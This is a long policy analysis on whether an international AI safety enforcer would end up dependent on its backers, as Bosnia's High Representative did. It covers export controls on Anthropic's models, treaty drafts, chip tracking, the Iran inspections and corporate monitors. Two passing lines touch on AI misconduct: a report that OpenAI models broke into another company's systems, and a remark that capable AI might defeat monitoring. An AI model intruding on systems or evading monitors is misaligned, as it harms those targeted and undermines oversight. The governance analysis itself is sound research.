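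The department began to ease the controls three days later. A letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. The department had lifted the controls on both models by 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

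The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, and that the department warned it could reimpose the controls. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic said a new filter blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic also said government researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think that of the old safeguards, the withdrawal is harder to justify, but this is the company's account of their findings.

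The episode showed that a government could stop a leading model within hours, but few rules governed how it did so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had not used a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI policy* concluded that the United States had no clear, public process for restricting a model. Even Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a statute set out a fair and transparent procedure.

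On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration reportedly finished its framework for new models in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. A company can refuse a request under it, but knows what happened to Anthropic within two weeks of the executive order's promise of voluntary cooperation. Ashdown got defence and tax reforms through Bosnia's parliament in a similar way, because politicians knew what he could do if they refused.

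### Deciding in the developer's place

No regulator can take over an AI developer's safety decisions the way American regulators can take over a failing bank and run it. The European Commission comes closest when it orders a developer to reduce a risk, but the developer still works out how.

The US president has a broader power under the Defense Production Act and can require companies to accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. This could change what a developer supplies and to whom. Congress did not design the Act to set a company's safety rules, and a government could just as easily use it to get a model sooner.

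### Proposals for an international body

Singapore's two proposals are the most modest of the recent ones, and neither would let anyone overrule a developer. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that it was too late to ask for a pause. He proposed a framework convention, a treaty in which governments settle general principles first and add detailed obligations later. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) mentions common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. A month later, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a trial of international incident reporting so that countries and companies could learn from each other's failures, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting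 pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

In a 2025 review of international agreements on AI safety, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty that would allow much stronger intervention. It would require rigorous oversight of any developer using more than a set amount of computing power. Auditors would examine the developer's models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could overrule a developer only by pausing development if the risks were unacceptable.

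The most detailed draft treaty comes from Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic if anyone builds it soon. Under their November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that ban training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, probably needed about twenty times that many. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be legal but monitored.

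To check compliance, governments would move AI chips, including any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, into declared facilities. Inspectors would monitor these facilities and could investigate suspected secret ones. Members could respond to a dangerous violation with measures as severe as sabotaging or destroying the equipment. Under the draft, each government would enforce the ban on its own companies, so the international body would mostly deal with states. Developers would have few decisions left for anyone to overrule, because the treaty would already determine whether they could train more powerful models.

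If every member of such a body had to approve an inspection or a pause, a developer's home government could always block it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, when one member requests a surprise inspection of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. The High Representative's decisions can similarly take effect without a prior vote by the Steering Board. But no state has ever requested a surprise inspection under the convention, so a strong rule may go unused.

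Writers on AI governance usually borrow from nuclear inspection, aviation safety or financial regulation. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison with Bosnia or international administration more generally.

### The closest match to the Bonn powers

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 is the closest parallel so far to the High Representative's powers. It took effect almost immediately, without a hearing or a vote, and rested on a legal text that did not clearly allow it. The EU's power to recall a model has a much firmer legal basis and a fairer procedure, but it applies only to the EU market and remains untested.

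The department could forbid access to a model, but it could not write Anthropic's safety policy or dismiss its executives, whereas a High Representative could impose laws and dismiss ministers in Bosnia. The department's letter concerned exports and did not enforce a safety commitment. It also applied to only one company, while competitors kept selling similar models. An enforcer of a pact among developers would have to bind all of them, including those outside the United States.

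## Would an international AI enforcer depend on outside support in the same way?

The argument that an AI enforcer would end up as dependent as the High Representative has three premises:

- An enforcer with no means of coercion of its own relies on its backers.
- The backers' interests diverge over time.
- The parties notice this and start to defy the enforcer.

Almost any international body for AI would also depend on backers. Its inspectors would have no police, and every data centre they visited would be on some government's territory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty in which a technical body coordinates verification, but an Executive Council makes the decisions, and its first members are the United States and China. Governments would carry out all the penalties,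 such as export controls, sanctions, visa bans and, if those fail, disrupting the forbidden work.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an even simpler arrangement. States would use functions built into AI chips to check each other's compliance, and a state that caught another cheating would retaliate, probably by ceasing to comply itself. This needs no enforcer, and the threat of retaliation may be enough to deter cheating between two powers that can both retaliate. But retaliating ends the agreement, and it comes too late if the cheater has already trained a model that gives it a lasting lead.

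Open defiance is less likely from AI companies than it was from Republika Srpska. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter with a doubtful legal basis, whereas Republika Srpska had armed police to block an arrest. A company that objected to an international ruling would more likely ask its own government for protection, and that government could defy the enforcer on the company's behalf.

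### When the backers are also the hosts

The governments that backed the High Representative disagreed about Bosnia, but they were not among the parties he policed. An international AI enforcer's main backers would be the United States and China, which also host the leading AI developers it would regulate.

Bosnia's neighbours, Croatia and the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, were in a somewhat similar position. Both signed Annex 10 while their leaders backed nationalist parties inside Bosnia, but neither had a seat on the Steering Board. A council of the United States and China would be like a Steering Board of Croatia and Yugoslavia, each with a say over penalties against its own allies.

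The earlier example of a pact shows why the voting rule matters. With its invented numbers, cheating alone was no longer advantageous once the probability that the backers would act reached about 0.56. Suppose a company's own government would support a penalty with probability 0.3, the rival government would support it with probability 0.9, and they decide independently.

| Rule | Probability of a penalty | Does it deter cheating? |
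|---|---|---|
| Both governments must agree | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | No |
| Either government can act alone | 1 − (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.93 | Yes |

The rule that deters cheating also lets one nuclear power decide alone to punish the other's companies. Cyprus's guarantors had a similar right to act alone, and one of them invaded the island.

A willing host state, however, would be a stronger backer than any the High Representative had in Bosnia. It can send inspectors into a data centre, cut the power and prosecute executives under its own laws. Outside support for an AI enforcer would therefore vary more than it did in Bosnia, from very strong to almost none, depending on whether the host wanted a commitment enforced.

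A host might support a penalty against its own company if it feared the company's model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish violations elsewhere. This is plausible for the first few years, but worry may not sustain support for longer. Foreign governments gradually withdrew nearly all their soldiers from Bosnia, even though they all still cared whether the peace held.

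### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time. They talked about guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). At the White House in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xi has called for AI to stay under human control and for the two countries to learn from each other, "not guard against each other" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*).

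The two governments' accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language account says Xi wants the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

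Official summaries of summits are short, so the omission doesn't prove Bessent wrong, but it would be a serious problem for an enforcer, which needs a text that both sides accept. "Human control" could cover anything from missiles to chatbots, while Bessent's version covers only military action. Neither wording would help an inspector decide whether a company had broken a promise to test a model. The Dayton Agreement was more detailed, with eleven annexes, but lawyers still argued for years over two phrases in one of them.

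Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over these controls was still unresolved after the meeting. An AI enforcer would need to rely on US control over access to chips, but the United States, one of its two main backers, is already using that control against China, the other.

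### What could replace troops

An AI enforcer might rely on economic pressure instead of soldiers, because developers need chips, customers and money. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Source of pressure | Who holds it | How quickly it bites | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New advanced chips | The United States and a few suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea | Months to years | Chips already sold keep working |
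| Cloud computing | Mostly American companies, under American law | Hours to days | Some developers own their data centres |
| Market access | The EU, the United States, China and other large markets | Days to months | Developers can still use a model internally |
| Insurance | Private insurers, if a law requires cover | Up to a year, when a policy comes up for renewal | Rich companies and governments can cover their own losses |

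Chips are the most promising because so few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. Governments could track every new chip from the factory or, in the worst case, stop production. But a developer that already has 100,000 chips could break its commitments without buying more.

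These suppliers are all in the United States or in places that depend on it for their security, and Barnett notes that most AI chips are in American data centres. The pressure therefore works much better against Chinese developers than against American ones. To penalise an American company, Taiwan or the Netherlands would probably have to defy Washington. The pressure may fade even against China. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the chips they could still buy because China was building its own supply, though he thought China was many years behind.

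Cloud companies can act fastest, since they can suspend a customer's account. This would hurt a developer that rents its computing power, such as Anthropic, far more than Google, which owns its data centres. More governments have control over market access, and the EU already has the power to recall a model. China has little of this leverage over the leading American developers, because they don't offer their main services there.

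Insurance works well as an enforcement tool in shipping, where twelve mutual insurers cover about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and many ports turn away ships without cover. But Russia has kept exporting oil under sanctions by using old tankers with obscure insurers. No major government is known to require AI developers to insure against a catastrophe, so insurers cannot yet pressure them by withholding cover.

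### Hidden chips and released models

This pressure weakens if developers can use chips that nobody is monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, but about a million could remain unaccounted for. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they leave few records.

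The next table shows what an outsider could see of a hidden site and how quickly the site could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. The descriptions come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The times assume that each chip is equivalent to an Nvidia H100 and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum.

| Chips | What an outsider could see | Time to reach the limit |
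|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling equipment for the size of the building | 3 days |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 4 weeks |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | 10 months |

Satellites can find most sites with 10,000 chips if nobody is hiding them, but as sites get smaller they soon become hard to tell from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten base this on a single study, in which a program classifying satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better. Even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if it were deliberately concealed.

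A fixed limit also covers less of the danger each year. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. At the lower rate, a job that needs 10,000 chips today needs 1,000 in about two years. At the higher rate, the same drop takes about seven months. Scher and Thiergart add in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that it may be very difficult to build monitoring that highly capable AI systems cannot defeat.

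Released models are even harder to control. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and Barnett says nobody knows how to prove that every copy has been deleted. In Bosnia, by contrast, a High Representative could annul a law years after parliament passed it. Controls on chips and cloud computing can still slow the training of a successor model.

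### The inspectors and Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates inspection from punishment. Its inspectors check whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) uses this system as a model for controlling AI chips. The case of Iran shows how the IAEA system works when the states that support the inspectors disagree.

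In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators expected Russia or China to veto any attempt to reimpose UN sanctions, so they reversed the usual procedure. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so a single government could bring the sanctions back.

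The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of sanctions on Iran on 28 August. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, but a Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of fifteen votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months also failed, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China refused to recognise them. After the IAEA's board demanded more information in November, Iran declared the Cairo agreement void.

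Another war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By November the inspectors still had no access to the sites bombed in 2025 and could not verify Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium. They had never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025. Liechtenstein's (2026) *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that the inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began.

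*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States and the three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has an obvious motive to hide its uranium, but a country under threat of attack also has reason to keep inspectors away from what it has left.

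The automatic penalty worked as designed, in that the sanctions returned despite the objections of two permanent members, but they did not bring the inspectors back. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage, and China, Iran's main oil customer, did not accept the new ones. The Bosnian argument mostly concerns backers who fail to act, whereas in Iran two backers acted on their own and the inspectors lost their access.

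An AI treaty that allowed members to destroy a rival's equipment could have the same problem. Inspectors would learn where the most important data centres were and how they worked, and a host that feared an attack might want to keep inspectors out.

The nuclear precedent is also weakest for the two countries that matter most in AI. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the United States or China to accept inspections, although both accept them voluntarily at some sites. Either country can also veto Security Council sanctions against itself. A similar system for AI could restrain smaller countries but would leave out most of the leading developers.

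### Making the enforcer less dependent

Guaranteed funding is the easiest remedy, but it would probably help least. The High Representative's office kept working in 2026 even though some governments had not paid their share. An AI enforcer would need far more money, but a 0.1 per cent levy on chips could provide it, raising $300 million on every $300 billion of sales. With guaranteed funding, however, governments would lose a peaceful way to close the enforcer if it outlived its purpose.

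If no single state had been able to block an appointment, the board would have filled the High Representative's post in June 2026. But the states that opposed the choice could then have withheld their sanctions, soldiers or money, which is why the board hesitated. Milojević reports in *Privremeni šef OHR-a kao simbol dubljih podjela Zapada o BiH* that experts saw the temporary appointment of an American as a sign of deeper Western divisions.

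A simpler rule would keep each official in office until a successor arrived. It would have helped at the World Trade Organization, where the United States blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, the appeals body had too few judges to hear cases. But the rule would give anyone who likes the current official a reason to delay choosing a successor. Washington may have such a reason while Louis Crishock runs the OHR.

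Penalties could also apply unless a majority stopped them. The High Representative's decisions and the sanctions on Iran already took effect without a vote, but the difficulty in both cases was getting people to carry them out. AI chips might avoid this difficulty under one proposal, in which a chip would stop running if the enforcer did not renew its licence. No government would have to act, so enforcement would depend much less on the backers' willingness to act.

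This is the only remedy that could give the enforcer coercive power of its own. But as Barnett points out, the technology has to get past the prototype stage and withstand attacks by governments. Older chips would have no lock, and a host state could seize a data centre and try to remove the locks on newer chips. Licences would therefore restrain companies better than they would a determined state.

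They would also create an enforcer that was hard to restrain. A mistake or a stolen key could shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on. Ashdown's dismissals of 2004, which no court could review, are a warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests that a verifier start with requests for clarification and focused investigations before demanding temporary pauses or imposing partial penalties. That would limit the damage from a mistake but give a cheater more time.

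Several independent backers would make it harder for a company or government to escape penalties by winning over one of them, as Republika Srpska's leaders did with Washington. If three governments each had a 0.3 probability of imposing a sufficient penalty and decided independently, the probability that at least one would act would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66, which is enough to deter cheating in the example. Real governments watch each other, so the probability would be lower if they all hesitated for the same reasons. Each additional government that can act alone also increases the chance of a mistaken or self-interested penalty.

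Somebody also has to be able to stop an enforcer that abuses its power. If the United States and China must both agree to stop a penalty, each can keep an unfair one in force against the other's companies, but if either can stop it alone, each can protect its own companies from any penalty. Barring the accused company's host country from voting would solve this in a larger council, but in a council of two it would leave the decision to the host's main rival. This is a good reason to include other countries from the start, although Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the agreement more quickly.

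## Would an international AI enforcer weaken developers' own responsibility for safety?

Even with dependable backers, an AI enforcer could have Bosnia's other problem, that the people being supervised leave hard decisions to their supervisor. Critics of the High Representative usually also object that a foreign official should not overrule elected politicians. A company can't make that democratic objection, but its managers may well start waiting for the enforcer to decide.

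### Who can claim a right to decide?

When Schmidt changed the Federation's constitution, he overruled people whom Bosnians had elected and could vote out. The public does not elect an AI developer's executives, and governments routinely tell companies what they may sell. A company has no right to govern itself, though it can fairly ask for clear rules and a hearing.

The democratic argument may even favour an enforcer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that developers must slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If private executives now set the pace, an outside body controlled by elected governments could give the public more say.

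A state has a much better claim when the enforcer overrules its laws. Suppose Congress decided after public hearings that developers could release a certain kind of model, and an international council then forbade it. American voters would have lost the decision to people they could not remove, much as Bosnians did. Congress would at least have approved the treaty first, whereas Bosnia's parliament never voted on the Bonn powers. But that approval would matter less over time, as new voters inherited a treaty they had not chosen. A right to withdraw would help, though a government could then leave just before the enforcer ruled against one of its companies.

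### Waiting for the enforcer

The worry about responsibility also applies inside a company, where managers don't face elections. Suppose a product team wants to release a model that the safety team thinks is dangerous. The manager who decides values stopping an unsafe release at 4, the same value the party leader placed on a law in the earlier example, but refusing would also mean lost sales and quarrels with colleagues. An enforcer would catch and stop an unsafe release half the time, so leaving the refusal to the enforcer is worth half as much to the manager, or 2.

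| Cost of refusing | Without an enforcer | With an enforcer | Share of unsafe releases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Manager refuses | Manager approves and waits | Falls from 100% to 50% |
| 5 | Manager approves | Manager approves and waits | Rises from 0% to 50% |
| 5, falling to 1 if rivals must wait too | Manager approves | Manager refuses | Rises from 0% to 100% |

A cost of 3 might describe delaying a minor product, which the company could do without much trouble. The enforcer does harm in this case, because a manager who would have refused to release the product now lets somebody else take the blame for stopping it. A cost of 5 is more like delaying a flagship model when a rival's launch is a week away. Nobody inside the company would have refused to release that model, so the enforcer doesn't displace an internal refusal.

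An international enforcer could make it easier for AI developers to put safety first, an effect with no close equivalent in Bosnia. Leaders there lost support among their own voters when they compromised, and a decree did little to change what those voters thought. An AI developer that refuses to proceed on safety grounds is at a disadvantage largely because its rivals carry on. An enforcer that holds all of them to the same rule removes much of that disadvantage, and the safety team may then win arguments it used to lose.

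Even if the safety team becomes less careful, it and an outside reviewer may still catch more dangerous flaws together than the team did alone. Suppose the team alone misses 10 per cent of flaws, and the reviewer misses 10 per cent of those that get past the team. If the team became less careful and missed 30 per cent, only 3 per cent would escape both. But if the reviewer misses half, more flaws escape than before once the team misses more than 20 per cent. These figures assume that the reviewer and the team miss different flaws. A reviewer who mostly reads the developer's own test results will tend to miss the same ones.

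### Anthropic's internal checks

Anthropic has published fairly detailed rules about who can block which decisions. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and generally elect and remove a majority of the board. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, until the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days.

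Anthropic's trust doesn't fully control the company's board. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one designated seat and let employees vote on it. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

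The trust's role in decisions about particular models is smaller still. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They then inform the board and the trust. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those other developers create anyway. The trust can also demand an outside review, and it approves the reviewers.

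Earlier versions of the policy contained a firmer check. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing in the new policy that if one developer pauses alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz records in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

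Competition can explain why Anthropic dropped its promise, but dependence on an international enforcer cannot, because none was available. An enforcer that also bound competitors would have weakened the company's main argument for dropping the promise. When Anthropic (2026) announced the new policy, it credited the old one with making staff build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. This is the company's judgment of itself, but it suggests that a firm requirement can strengthen a safety team's position inside a company.

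Anthropic retained some conditional promises. For example, it will match its competitors' precautions, and delay its own models as long as that takes, if it has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can show they have contained catastrophic risk. A developer can rarely get such evidence about its rivals. An enforcer with inspectors could supply it, and so trigger Anthropic's own commitment.

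On 30 November, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety-related work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He called the delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

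So developers do have some internal sense of responsibility that an enforcer could weaken, but it is limited. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Reuters' observation that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, while Amodei, its chief executive, wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. The wait Anthropic has adopted on its own is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei thinks the law should require.

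Voluntary restraint is also hard to predict. In the summer, OpenAI paused training after its models broke into another company's systems, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such slowdowns were a good first step but "ad hoc", and that the industry needed slowdowns outsiders could predict and verify.

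### Companies under supervision

Other industries have more experience of outside supervision, and Facebook is an example of a weak form of it. In 2012 it settled a privacy case with the Federal Trade Commission, the main US regulator for consumer privacy. The FTC (2012) said the order would require independent privacy audits every two years for twenty years. Facebook (2013) submitted the first audit with a letter saying it was pleased that the assessor had found its privacy programme effective.

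The accounting firm PwC reached the same conclusion in 2017. EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy of PwC's report, pointed out that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already harvested data on 87 million users by then. After the scandal became public and the regulator reopened its investigation, PwC found in 2019 that the controls were not effective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

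The design of the audits explains much of this. *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) found that Facebook and Google chose a type of audit that relies on management's own assertions. Facebook's managers wrote the criteria, and the assessor looked for evidence that the company met them. Gray quotes a security expert who compared a similar scheme to a high jump over a bar that the athlete designed.

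Nobody knows how Facebook would have behaved without the audits, so we can't conclude that they made it careless. A simpler explanation that fits the evidence is that the audits were poor and gave false reassurance. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules. The new assessor had to do its own testing rather than rely mainly on management, and the FTC could approve or remove the assessor. This assessor found several gaps. According to MLex, it also observed that in nearly all effective privacy programmes, the teams that build a product are responsible for its daily controls. Better outside checking therefore seems compatible with keeping responsibility inside the company.

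Boeing had the opposite arrangement, in which the regulator borrowed the company's staff. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let about 1,500 Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf, and roughly 45 officials oversaw them. Engineers in this role reported to the FAA until 2009 and to Boeing managers afterwards. In a 2016 company survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. A committee of the US House of Representatives later found that four of the employees did not tell the FAA about a simulator test they knew of, in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in new flight-control software. The software contributed to two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

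Boeing's engineers were often closer to the problem than the FAA was, which is the usual argument for delegating. But they had little protection when the schedule was at stake. In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA the power to approve the individual company employees who act on the agency's behalf. An AI enforcer would also be tempted to delegate, because the people who understand a new model best work for its developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access, who would have some of the same knowledge without working for the developer.

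Prosecutors and judges sometimes appoint a monitor after serious misconduct. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted that weak controls had let drug traffickers launder at least $881 million. It paid $1.9 billion and accepted a monitor for five years. In 2015 American prosecutors told the court that progress was too slow and that senior managers in one US business had resisted critical findings by the bank's own auditors. The monitorship ended on time in 2017, but Britain's financial regulator later fined HSBC £64 million for poor monitoring of transactions between 2010 and 2018, which included the entire monitorship.

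Apple's monitor had a more limited task. A judge appointed him in 2013 after ruling that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books. Apple fought him over his fees and access, but two years later the Justice Department accepted that Apple's competition training had improved considerably, and he left. Neither case shows that the monitor made managers less responsible. At HSBC, the internal auditors were already losing arguments, and the monitor at least brought those arguments to a court's attention. But companies get monitors because something has gone badly wrong, so their experience may not apply to a developer with a healthy safety team.

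### Inspection by rivals

American companies that run nuclear reactors supervise each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it from 1 to 5. Chief executives learn each other's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

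The political scientist Joseph Rees called the nuclear companies "hostages of each other" in a 1994 book, because an accident at one could close them all. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) doesn't account for all of that drop, since regulators also tightened their rules and companies lose money when a reactor shuts down unexpectedly.

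Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. INPO knew the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in detail and complained about them for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its criticism to the board, and the company's top executives left. The company took the problems seriously only after the regulator used a power that INPO lacked. Both bodies could also miss a danger, as they did at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick.

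Like nuclear plant operators, AI developers fear that one company's disaster would bring harsh rules for everyone. But most electricity companies had regional monopolies in INPO's early years, so they could show each other their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. An INPO for AI would probably need inspectors who don't work for rivals, a legal exemption for sharing safety information, and a regulator able to stop a release.

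### When should an enforcer step in?

High Representatives often acted without waiting for local procedures, holding a hearing or setting an end date. An AI enforcer could do all three, but each safeguard takes time.

The most useful limit on an enforcer is to let it act only after a developer's own procedures have failed. Each developer could name a safety officer with the right to refuse a release. If the chief executive overrode a refusal, the case would go to the enforcer automatically, which would give the officer more influence inside the company. Delaware and California already support OpenAI's safety committee in this way. The enforcer would still need spot checks, since a timid officer might never refuse. It could also publish how often it had to overrule each company, so that managers who waited for it to act would risk their company's reputation.

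Written reasons and a hearing help a developer correct the fault rather than just obey. An independent panel could review the enforcer's orders, as the Venice Commission wanted for dismissals in Bosnia. But if the leading companies are only a few months apart, a developer could lose its entire lead during a three-month hearing, even if it wins. The enforcer could therefore stop a release first and hold the hearing during the next two weeks, after which the order would lapse unless the panel renewed it.

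The possibility of an irreversible mistake is a reason to stop releases quite readily. Suppose a two-week hold does 1 unit of harm and a catastrophic release does 1,000. The hold is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1 per cent chance that it prevents the catastrophe. At that threshold, 999 holds out of 1,000 would turn out to be unnecessary. Developers would soon regard the enforcer as the real decision-maker, which is what the limits were meant to prevent.

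The example of the manager suggests how to avoid this problem. As with decrees in Bosnia, waiting for an outsider to intervene does the most harm when the outsider intervenes only some of the time, and little when it intervenes almost never or almost always. So the enforcer should review every decision in a few categories and leave nearly all others to the developer.

Publishing a model's weights should always require a review, because nobody can recall the copies. Offering a model through the company's own servers is easier to undo, as Anthropic's withdrawals in June showed. But withdrawing a model doesn't undo a cyberattack it has already helped with, and some of the greatest risks may come from models a company uses only internally, so the list of decisions that always need review would have to include some of these cases too. Governments should fix that list in the treaty and vote on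 it again every few years, or it could grow as the meaning of "emergency" did in Bosnia.

Automatic expiry is also riskier for AI than it was for Bosnian laws. Parliament can pass an imposed law again if it lapses by mistake, but if a ban on publishing weights lapses because the council is deadlocked, the developer can release weights that nobody has judged safe. Such a ban should stay in force until the panel lifts it, and the developer should be able to demand a new decision every 90 days, made by simple majority and with written reasons.
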